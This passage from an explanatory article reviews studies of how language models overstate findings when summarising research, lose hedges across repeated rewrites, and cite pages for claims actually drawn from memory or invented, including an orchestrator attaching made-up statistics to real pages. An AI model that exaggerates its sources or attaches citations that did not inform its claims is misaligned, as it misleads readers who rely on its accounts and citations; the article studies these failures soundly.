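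Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the full-length articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a summary being generalised were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. But the experts were writing for other experts, and other writers, such as press officers, might have exaggerated more.

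### Is a change of tense an overstatement?

The coding depends heavily on tense. Generic statements are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the counts by type for the four older models, and for each one the total number of specific overgeneralisations equals the number of shifts from past to present tense.

Some of these shifts are trivial. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparison and the cautious word "associated", but changed "was" to "is". The study counts this as an overgeneralisation, but most people would probably accept DeepSeek's version under the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

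The same coding can miss a more serious change. The conclusion in the calvorin abstract, that the drug "may prevent migraines in some adults", already counts as generalised because it is in the present tense. A summary that read "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" would drop "may" and "some" without adding to the count.

Other examples are clearly overstatements. One trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This leaves out the doses, the duration and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

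In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study detects departures from cautious wording but doesn't show which ones are unreasonable. He argues that abstracts are short and guarded, whereas people expect a summary to help them make sense of the findings. Scientists often generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their papers.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the evidence justifies some generalisations, though they did not assess which. They reply that a summary should be judged against the original text. Someone who asks for a summary has not asked for a broader conclusion. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalisation can seem helpful until one realises it has changed the meaning of the research. The study's results for full-length articles also weaken Grawitch's objection.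 Those articles have discussion sections, and the models' summaries still had 6.7 times the articles' odds of being generalised.

The reply is convincing for cited answers, because a citation credits the claim to a particular source. If other evidence justifies a broader claim, the answer should cite that evidence or present the claim as the AI's own inference. But under this norm a change of tense need not count as an overstatement, so the study's rates are better read as how often summaries use broader wording than as how often they mislead.

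Judging an answer only against its source also means accepting the source's exaggerations. *RIGOURATE* (2026) addresses this problem, which it calls overclaiming, where a paper's wording makes a claim stronger than its own evidence supports. One abstract in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee reported that disinformation had "strong detrimental effects" on people's belief in climate change, but gave an effect size of −0.16, which psychologists would usually call small. ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation "significantly undermines" those beliefs, which is close to the abstract's wording and, like it, makes the effect sound larger than −0.16 suggests.

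Models may also accept broad claims more readily than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5's responses favoured generics for reporting science, while the human respondents' clearly did not. According to the paper, the models' ratings may sometimes be appropriate, but a generic can mislead even when the result is robust, because it hides differences between individuals.

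### Lost hedges in newer models

Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text. The generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this test anecdotal, and one article is not enough to show that the problem has gone away.

Belem and colleagues tested newer models on a larger scale, but they measured certainty instead of tense. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then the change in a rewrite is

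δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain. "Certainty distortion" is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, so it includes changes in both directions.

The certainty of a single sentence is hard to score, so Belem and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the certainty of the two texts in each pair. They gave it each pair twice, once in each order, without identifying the original. They also asked 129 people to compare a sample of 240 pairs. The people often disagreed with each other (an alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for a person on this task.

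The source texts were 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models changed the certainty of the scientific findings in 37.5% to 64% of cases when paraphrasing them, and in 44% to 75% when rewriting them as if for *The New York Times*. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, so news style alone does not seem to explain the models' changes, though the human writers had more context and different aims.

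Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Four of the five raised it in 50% to 75% of the scientific findings that were originally least certain, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Results for the largest models show that this pattern was not universal.

| Model | News rewriting: more certain | News rewriting: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
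|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 toned findings down twice as often as it strengthened them when writing news, and did the opposite with radiology reports. How often a model overstates findings can therefore depend on the task.

In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases, both compared with the original. This increase could matter for cited answers if the cited page is itself an AI summary of another source.

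In a further test, models processed whole documents, including 500 academic abstracts that they summarised as if for a literature review. Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This test is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee studied, and its results point in the same direction as theirs. But Belem and colleagues have not yet checked this version of their judge against human ratings.

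The two studies report conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised summaries, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty, mostly upwards. Both results could be right, since Peters and Chin-Yee mainly tracked tense and Belem and colleagues tracked certainty.

Hedges are so common in research that losing them matters in most subjects. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found them in nearly all articles in most fields, with the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that conversational hedges became less frequent when transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos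 on medical subjects were shortened. Formal hedges did not change significantly in the version of the test that used retrieval. Conversational hedges such as "I guess" may therefore be more likely to disappear than formal ones such as "may".

### Overstatement in answers with citations

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the model a text to summarise or reword, as did Belem and colleagues. By contrast, a search tool has to answer a question, often from several pages, and may use only a sentence or two from each. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to this. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 questions that could be answered from the guidelines. The models had to answer each question in two or three short sentences and support every claim with a word-for-word quotation.

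An LLM judge then compared each claim with its quotation. If the quotation did not fully support the claim, the judge chose one of four reasons. Three are forms of overstatement:

- **Strength inflation:** the claim makes a recommendation stronger, for example by turning "should" into "must".
- **Scope inflation:** the claim covers more people, for example all patients instead of those with diabetes.
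- **Causal upgrade:** the claim presents an association as a cause.

The fourth, "unsupported addition", means the quotation covers only part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues repeated the judging with two other models. The table adds up their results for all 7,049 claims that had a valid quotation.

| Judge | Strength | Scope | Causal | All overstatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 293 | 115 | 12 | 420 (6.0%) |
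| GPT-5 mini | 196 | 166 | 17 | 379 (5.4%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 216 | 71 | 11 | 298 (4.2%) |

The judges' totals were roughly the same, but their counts for each form differed. GPT-5 mini's count of scope inflation was more than twice Grok 4.3's. Zhang and colleagues compared the main judge with two human annotators and found good agreement on how far the quotation supported the claim, but they didn't check the reason it gave for any shortfall. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the figures for each form.

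The main judge found two contradictions and about 210 times as many overstatements. Additions were much more common, at 39% of claims. Rates of overstatement ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models did not always have lower rates. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.7% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

These rates could overestimate or underestimate how often answers overstate their sources. The judge saw only the quotation, so it may have marked some claims as overstated when the rest of the guideline supported the stronger wording. But each claim received only one label, so an overstatement may not have counted if the claim also had an unsupported addition. Guidelines are also an easy test in one respect, because their recommendations are worded firmly and leave fewer hedges to drop than a report of a single trial.

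Answers can also exaggerate how relevant a cited source is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how AI systems report whether earlier work has already addressed a research question. Three of them, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, described 18% to 24% of the only partly related papers as near matches. Even when systems were given the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 near-match claims about them. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of the wrong near-match claims came with an acknowledgement that the question was still open. An answer can therefore exaggerate a particular source's relevance even when its overall conclusion is suitably cautious.

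### Assertive wording and misleading sources

Search results can also affect how sure an answer sounds. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 8B, on 100 questions, many about common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were misleading. When a model had answered a question correctly from memory but got it wrong with the passages, Yigit-Sert scored the wording of the wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive.

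Wrong answers based on three misleading passages scored higher than wrong answers based on three correct passages, by 1.61 points for GPT-4o and 1.59 for LLaMA 3.1. With one misleading passage, the differences were 1.17 and 0.87. Yigit-Sert gives no wording result for two misleading passages.

These differences are very large for a scale that runs from 0 to 2. They imply that GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged less than 0.4 when all the passages were correct, so most of them must have been hedged. Some may not have been false, because Yigit-Sert marked an answer as incorrect if it failed to express the right fact, which could include a reply that the passages did not settle the question. If so, the comparison is partly between cautious non-answers and confident errors. Yigit-Sert also labelled the wording by hand and reports no check by a second annotator, so expectations about the result could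 have influenced the scores.

An assertive answer can still be faithful to its source. Yigit-Sert had a model write the misleading passages and told it to sound confident, so an assertive wrong answer could match its source exactly. Overstatement is a clearer risk when the passages disagree. Given two misleading passages and one from the correct set about the number of neurons in the human brain, one answer gave the figure as "approximately 97 billion" and mentioned no disagreement. The prompt had asked for the most reliable information, in one sentence if possible, which left little room to explain that the sources conflicted.

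## When does a paraphrase change the meaning?

A paraphrase is harmless if it changes only the wording. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give the example of a recipe in which "200 g of butter" becomes "0.2 kg of butter". Changing it to 800 g would spoil the dish. A cited answer can also make a weaker claim than its source, because the source still supports it. A paraphrase becomes a problem when it lets a reader conclude something that the original wording did not.

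### Words, roles and references

The simplest way to change the meaning is to replace a word with a similar one that differs in severity. Niu and colleagues gave several models a news article about a section of trademark law that lets the government deny protection to marks that are "immoral", "scandalous" or "disparaging". One model wrote that the law "prohibits" such marks, which is much harsher, since a company can usually keep using a name it can't register. The model also changed "disparaging" to "disqualified", which makes the rule circular, and left the new word inside quotation marks.

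A small change in wording can also turn one claim into a different one. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a source that called Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria. In a model's output, Turkey became a "common route" for people joining a terrorist group. The easiest route is often popular, but it could still be one that few people take.

In another of their examples, changing one noun produces a contradiction. An illness had affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source, and people often say "passengers" when they mean everyone on board. But the model's wording contradicts the source's count of 95 passengers and raises the total to 105. If the source had given only the total, "100 passengers" would have been unsupported but not contradictory. The original annotators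 marked no error in this answer. When Yu and colleagues rechecked the dataset, they marked 3,540 further passages, about a quarter of which were similar numerical or logical errors.

When a model merges sentences, it can also attach a detail about one subject to another. An article in the collection of Niu and colleagues reported that a couple had divorced in 1968, and that the woman had no contact with the surviving members of the band until they met at the 2006 premiere of "The Beatles Love". A model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere, turning her reunion with the band into one with her former husband. The woman appears to be Cynthia Lennon, whose former husband died in 1980. A model can also swap names within a sentence. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) describes this as the typical form of an error about who did what.

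Pronouns cause similar mistakes. Suppose a source says, "Doctors replaced ibuprofen with calvorin because it was causing stomach pain." Most readers will see that "it" means ibuprofen, the drug the doctors stopped using. A model that rewrites the sentence without the pronoun has to name one of the drugs, and if it names the wrong one, the answer will list stomach pain as a side effect of calvorin.

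### Converting a number

Percentages are easy to get wrong because one change has two correct descriptions. If the share of adults who have migraines rises from 10% to 12%, it has risen by 2 percentage points, or by 20%.

| Wording | Correct? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The share rose by 2 percentage points. | Yes | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| The share rose by 20%. | Yes | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| The share rose by 2%. | No | A 2% rise would take it from 10% to 10.2% |
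| The share rose by 20 percentage points. | No | That would take it from 10% to 30% |

Both errors attach the wrong unit to a correct number. A model can also go wrong by reversing a comparison. If a share rises from 10% last year to 12% this year, this year's share is 20% higher than last year's, but last year's is 16.7% lower than this year's, not 20%, because the 2-point difference is now divided by 12 instead of 10.

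Converting between a percentage change and a change in percentage points requires the starting figure. If the cited page says only that migraines rose by 20%, readers can't work out the rise in percentage points from that page. A model that states it anyway must have found the starting figure elsewhere or guessed it.

### Why quoting is not enough

A system could avoid these errors by copying its sources word for word, but then it could not do much of what people want from it. It could not explain a medical paper in plain language, answer in English from a page in Thai, combine information from two pages in one sentence, or work out George Harrison's age from two dates.

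Copied text can mislead too. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied summaries made entirely of sentences or parts of sentences from the original. One CNN article said that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, "But they do leave their trash". "That's why", it continued, a team from the Indian army planned to climb the mountain and collect waste. One system left out the sentence about the trash, so the team seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers appear to have died while collecting litter.

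Sixteen systems each summarised 100 news articles, and human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the 1,600 summaries. Most of the problems were less serious than those in the Everest examples. In 15.4% of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and 10.7% had a loose end such as an opening "but" with nothing before it. In 3.9%, a pronoun or similar word referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection between statements. The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which kept neighbouring sentences together. The systems are old, but any tool that shows readers excerpts can still separate a sentence from the ones around it.

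### Rewriting a rewrite

An AI research tool may summarise a page in notes, turn the notes into a draft and edit the draft into a report. Each stage works from the previous stage's wording, so an error that enters early can survive to the end. If each rewriting preserves 97% of the claims, errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the share that survives four rewritings is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

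or about 89%. After ten rewritings it is 74%.

Laban and colleagues ran an experiment whose results can be compared with this sum. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music, with pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Each test consisted of ten such round trips, and a program written for each field scored how closely the result matched the original.

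The table shows the scores of the three best models. The figures in brackets are projected from the first score, assuming every round trip does the same proportional damage.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 88.9 (87.8) | 80.9 (72.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 82.5 (78.7) | 73.1 (55.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 82.0 (79.1) | 71.5 (55.6) |

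The simple sum works well for Gemini over four round trips but predicts too low a score over ten. One likely reason is that the scores are averages over easy and hard material. Seventeen of the models handled Python code without loss, which would keep the average up after other documents had deteriorated. A good first score also did not guarantee a good last one, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 began at 91.5 and 91.1 but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. These tasks are harder than paraphrasing a paragraph, so the scores are better evidence of how damage accumulates than of how much to expect in a cited answer.

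In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short texts in ordinary prose from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. The next table shows, in paraphrase, how a news item changed as Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated it into Thai and back.

| Round | What the English text reports | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall from his vehicle and write off a passing car worth £50,000. | |
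| 2 | A stone slab falls from the lorry and damages a car worth up to £50,000. | A milder verb; one slab instead of a load |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a rock falls from it and forces cars off the road. | The car's value has become the size of the fine, in a different currency |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it. | The vehicle at fault has become the victim |
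| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion. | The bus has become a car |

The text at round 2 would pass many checks, since a car that is a write-off is damaged. By round 10 the story is wrong, though the number 50,000 and the bend in the road are still there. One error also led to another. Once the driver had disappeared from the story, there was no one to fine, and the fine passed to a bus.

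Of the six languages tested, Thai reduced accuracy the most, and French, German and Dutch reduced it much less. In the most complicated chain, which used two models and four languages besides English, only 5.4% of the facts matched the original by the tenth round. Those models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and today's leading models should do far better. When Mohamed and colleagues had small models rephrase 30 news articles in English, accuracy also fell, but more steadily.

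Among newer models, the pattern depends on the text. Belem and colleagues found that certainty rose gradually over five paraphrases of radiology sentences, whereas scientific findings changed mostly on the first pass. The radiology sentences had about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, so the models had more hedges to remove. Even in the radiology test, certainty rose more slowly than it would have if the errors on each pass were independent. With a 20% chance of making a sentence more certain on each of five passes and no reversals, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have made 67% of the sentences more certain, rather than 40%.

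Temperature also affects the chain. When Mohamed and colleagues set it close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then levelled off. The model may have settled on wording that it could translate back and forth without further change. A stable text can still be inaccurate, because later rounds can preserve an error made in the first. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts that had gone through 100 AI-to-AI transmissions. The paper warns that readers may not notice what such a chain has filtered out, or may even prefer the result.

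### Tracing an error to one agent

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, contain such chains. Typically, a *searcher* finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a *researcher* writes notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the notes into a report. Each of these agents is a language model or search service with its own task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for identifying which agent introduced an error.

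The method compares each sentence with the input the agent had when writing it, instead of comparing only the final report with the web. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for passages in that input that support the sentence. It then checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent kept the citations. A sentence can fail in four ways.

- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
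- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had citations and the agent dropped them all. One orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders without citing the letter.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but left out one that it needed. A researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income and cited a press release. The release gave the investment, but the percentage came from other documents.

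Extracts need a different test because they are already in the source's words. The judge reads the whole page and decides whether it supports the extract. If it doesn't, the error is called "snippet missing context", which is the problem in the Everest summaries.

The method traces an error back from a faulty sentence in the final report, first testing the agent that wrote it. If that agent was faithful to its input, the method tests the agent that supplied the input, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches the original page.

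Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. They used 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per system for each question. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts that contained a mistake.

| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
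| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Many of the errors seem to occur when a system merges sources. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, whereas AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages returned for a query and has a far higher error rate. But the systems use different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. TrajectoryKit runs on a single small model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two use a more powerful model for the orchestrator than for the researchers. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains why those two orchestrators hallucinate less than the agents that supply them.

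Citation recall was 58.7% in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's, where the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real page. The rest were citation mistakes. Some of MS-Agent's citation mistakes were only clerical, because its reports cited internal notes that readers cannot open.

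The method probably attributes too large a share of the errors to the orchestrator. Tracing begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake, so if a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. The method also has no category for drift. A changed meaning should count as a hallucination, but the judge's instructions define "fully supported" as support for "most information" in the sentence, so a sentence with a small change in meaning could still count as fully supported. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method's labels matched theirs 76% of the time.

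A faithful paraphrase can make an earlier error harder to see. In one chain, AI-Q's researcher invented commands for scheduling the size of a computer cluster on Google's cloud service and cited Google's real documentation for them. The orchestrator condensed them to "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities" and kept the citation. An engineer who tried the original commands would soon have found that they didn't work, but the paraphrase leaves them out.

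These results suggested removing a stage of rewriting. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with extracts from the pages the notes cited, so that the orchestrator worked from the original wording. Over 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while the reports' overall quality score barely changed. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall about as much, to 69.6%, but raised precision less, to 91.0%. The standard errors on the recall figures were between 3 and 4 points, so the 5-point gains in recall could be partly luck.

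## How can one tell that a cited detail came from the model's memory?

A model can draw a fact from memory and cite a page for it, whether the page lacks the fact, contains it or contradicts it. The table shows an example of each case, again using the 1783 Treaty of Paris.

| Case | The passage gives | The answer gives | What comparing them reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory adds a detail | Only the date | John Adams as a signatory | An unsupported claim |
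| Memory agrees with the source | 1783 | 1783 | Nothing |
| Memory overrides the source | 1784, a misprint | 1783 | A contradiction |

Comparing the answer with its source can show that the added name and the overridden date don't match the source, but not that they came from memory. When memory and source agree, the comparison finds no error and gives no sign of where the detail came from. Yu, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) that such agreement is common, because the pages that systems retrieve often overlap with the models' training text.

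The way round this is to change what the model reads and see whether its answer or its citations change.

### A definition that includes causation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the preprint with the "Berlin" example, give a formal definition of reliance, which they call citation faithfulness. Let *A* be the set of documents that the model retrieved. Citing document *a* for claim *c* is faithful if:

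- *a* is in *A*,
- *a* supports *c*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

A post-rationalised citation meets the first two conditions but not the last. An overstatement can fail in a different way, because the model may have taken the claim from the page but exaggerated it so much that the page no longer supports it. Under this definition, that citation is also unfaithful.

In the 2024 preprint, Wallat and colleagues applied the conditions to the cited words, but in the published version they apply them to the underlying claim. The change matters because their system often attached a citation to just a few words, such as "Carl Weathers". A document can support the claim that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, but not a name by itself.

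Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences of the causal condition. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its memory. Adding an irrelevant document should leave the citations unchanged as long as the answer stays the same. They tested only the effect of irrelevant documents, and thought that testing the effect of altered information would require a better understanding of how a model reaches its answers.

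### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues ran the experiment on Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. Newer models have since replaced it. The model answered questions from real users and was given five Wikipedia passages with each one. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

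One question was who played Apollo Creed. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, cutting off a sentence about the state of the nation. The model gave the same answer as before, but cited the Nixon passage as well as its original two documents.

| Document that received the phrase | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, answers that cited the altered document for it |
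|---|---|---|
| One retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant one that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure is the share of trials in which the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It excludes the trials in which the phrase did not reappear, about a third of the total. Ordinary web pages rarely end with a stray copy of the answer, so the 57% is not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

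Citing the altered document also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken Carl Weathers's name from a good passage, then chosen its citations by looking for passages that contained the same words. The answer would then have come from a source, and only the extra citation would be wrong. Command R+ cited three documents for a typical statement, so it could add the altered one without dropping the right one. Word matching might also help explain why relevant documents were cited so much more often than unrelated ones, since the words "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about *Rocky* could pass for part of a cast list.

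The published version adds a check on whether the altered documents alone could have supplied the answer. Given only the altered document, the model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, so most of these documents probably did not contain enough information. But it reproduced the phrase in just 30% to 43% of cases when given only documents it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues had expected a higher figure for the original documents and almost zero for the altered ones. They suggest that the model's answers are unstable, which would make comparisons between two runs less reliable.

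Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On questions from the same collection, the model switched its citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 14.0% of cases, compared with 57% for Command R+. For unrelated passages, the rate was 10.8%, close to the 12% in the original experiment. On three other sets of questions, the rate for relevant passages ranged from 2.9% to 14.8%.

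One likely reason for the difference is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the correct one. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. They also counted every trial, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. Since the model, the length of the phrase and the scoring all differed, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the lower rate.

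Khan and Bhuyan's most useful addition was a control. When they altered passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the new answers cited those passages somewhere 79% to 90% of the time. That rate is high because they had selected passages that the answer cited, and without the alteration it was 100%. When they counted only citations for the relevant sentence, the rate was 11% to 20%. They also acknowledge that the model could have been following instructions in all these results, since the prompt told it to use only the passages and the altered passage did contain the words.

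### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, altered the relevant information itself. Their test, counterfactual substitution, works as follows.

1. The model receives the question "Who plays Snowman in Smokey and the Bandit?" and five passages. Its answer dates the film to 1977.
2. A program looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. It finds 1977 and checks that the question does not contain it.
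3. The program replaces 1977 with a false year, 1952, throughout the passages and their titles.
4. The model answers the question again, using the edited passages.
5. The program looks for both years in the new answer. If it finds only 1952, the model used the passages. If it finds only 1977, the model used its memory, because that year is no longer in the passages. If it finds neither, the case is undetermined.

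In this case, Qwen2.5-7B again gave the year as 1977 and cited three of the passages. For another question, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model followed its source, giving the absurd release date of "June 29, 1967".

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model on 800 factual questions each. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. "Memory claims" are claims where the model kept the original number.

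| Model | Memory claims, as a share of determined cases | Memory claims with a citation | Answers that objected to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 | 5 |

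Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they store more knowledge. The evidence for this trend comes mainly from the two smallest models, whose rates were clearly lower than the 14B model's. The differences among the three largest are less certain. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model and a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

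A citation is almost no help in telling where a claim came from. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they drew from memory and for 93% to 98% of those they took from the passages. The two smallest models often left out citations.

The 14B model often questioned the passages it was given, which the test had not allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year from the passages, 2029, but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and could be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as objecting if it gave both the original and the false value and questioned the source. A quarter of the 14B model's answers did so. The researchers treated these answers as claims from the passages because they did report the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of memory claims from 13.3% to 20.0%.

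People tended to disagree with the program about answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. Three annotators labeled 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the program's labels, and their majority label matched the program's 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program had attributed the answer to the passages and the annotators attributed it to the model's memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers were of this kind.

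Human checkers had earlier found a serious flaw in the test. At first, the program edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model could copy "2016" from the title, which the program would label a memory claim. In 31% to 95% of the supposed memory claims, depending on the model and questions, the original number was still visible in a title or in the question. The next table shows the effect of fixing this.

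| Model and questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual questions | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing lists | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The earlier rates had looked consistent, and Abbas and colleagues at first took them for a stable finding. Other experiments that replace facts in retrieved text could have the same flaw if they leave a copy of the original somewhere.

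The corrected rates still depend on the set-up. Showing Qwen2.5-7B four sample answers with citations, instead of none, raised its rate from 5.4% to 12.6%, whereas changing the number of passages made no clear difference. The test also works only for numbers, mostly dates. About 70% of the answers to factual questions contained a suitable number, but only about a fifth of the explanations and lists did. After the correction, the last two rows of the table are based on four and three memory claims. A model might rely on memory more or less often for names, causes or medical advice.

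### Is it wrong to reject a false date?

It is reasonable for a model not to repeat an absurd date. In one of the memory claims, Qwen2.5-7B kept 1037 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, although the passages now gave 1866, centuries after the empire had ended. The program produced 1866 because it recognised only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and scaled all others up or down.

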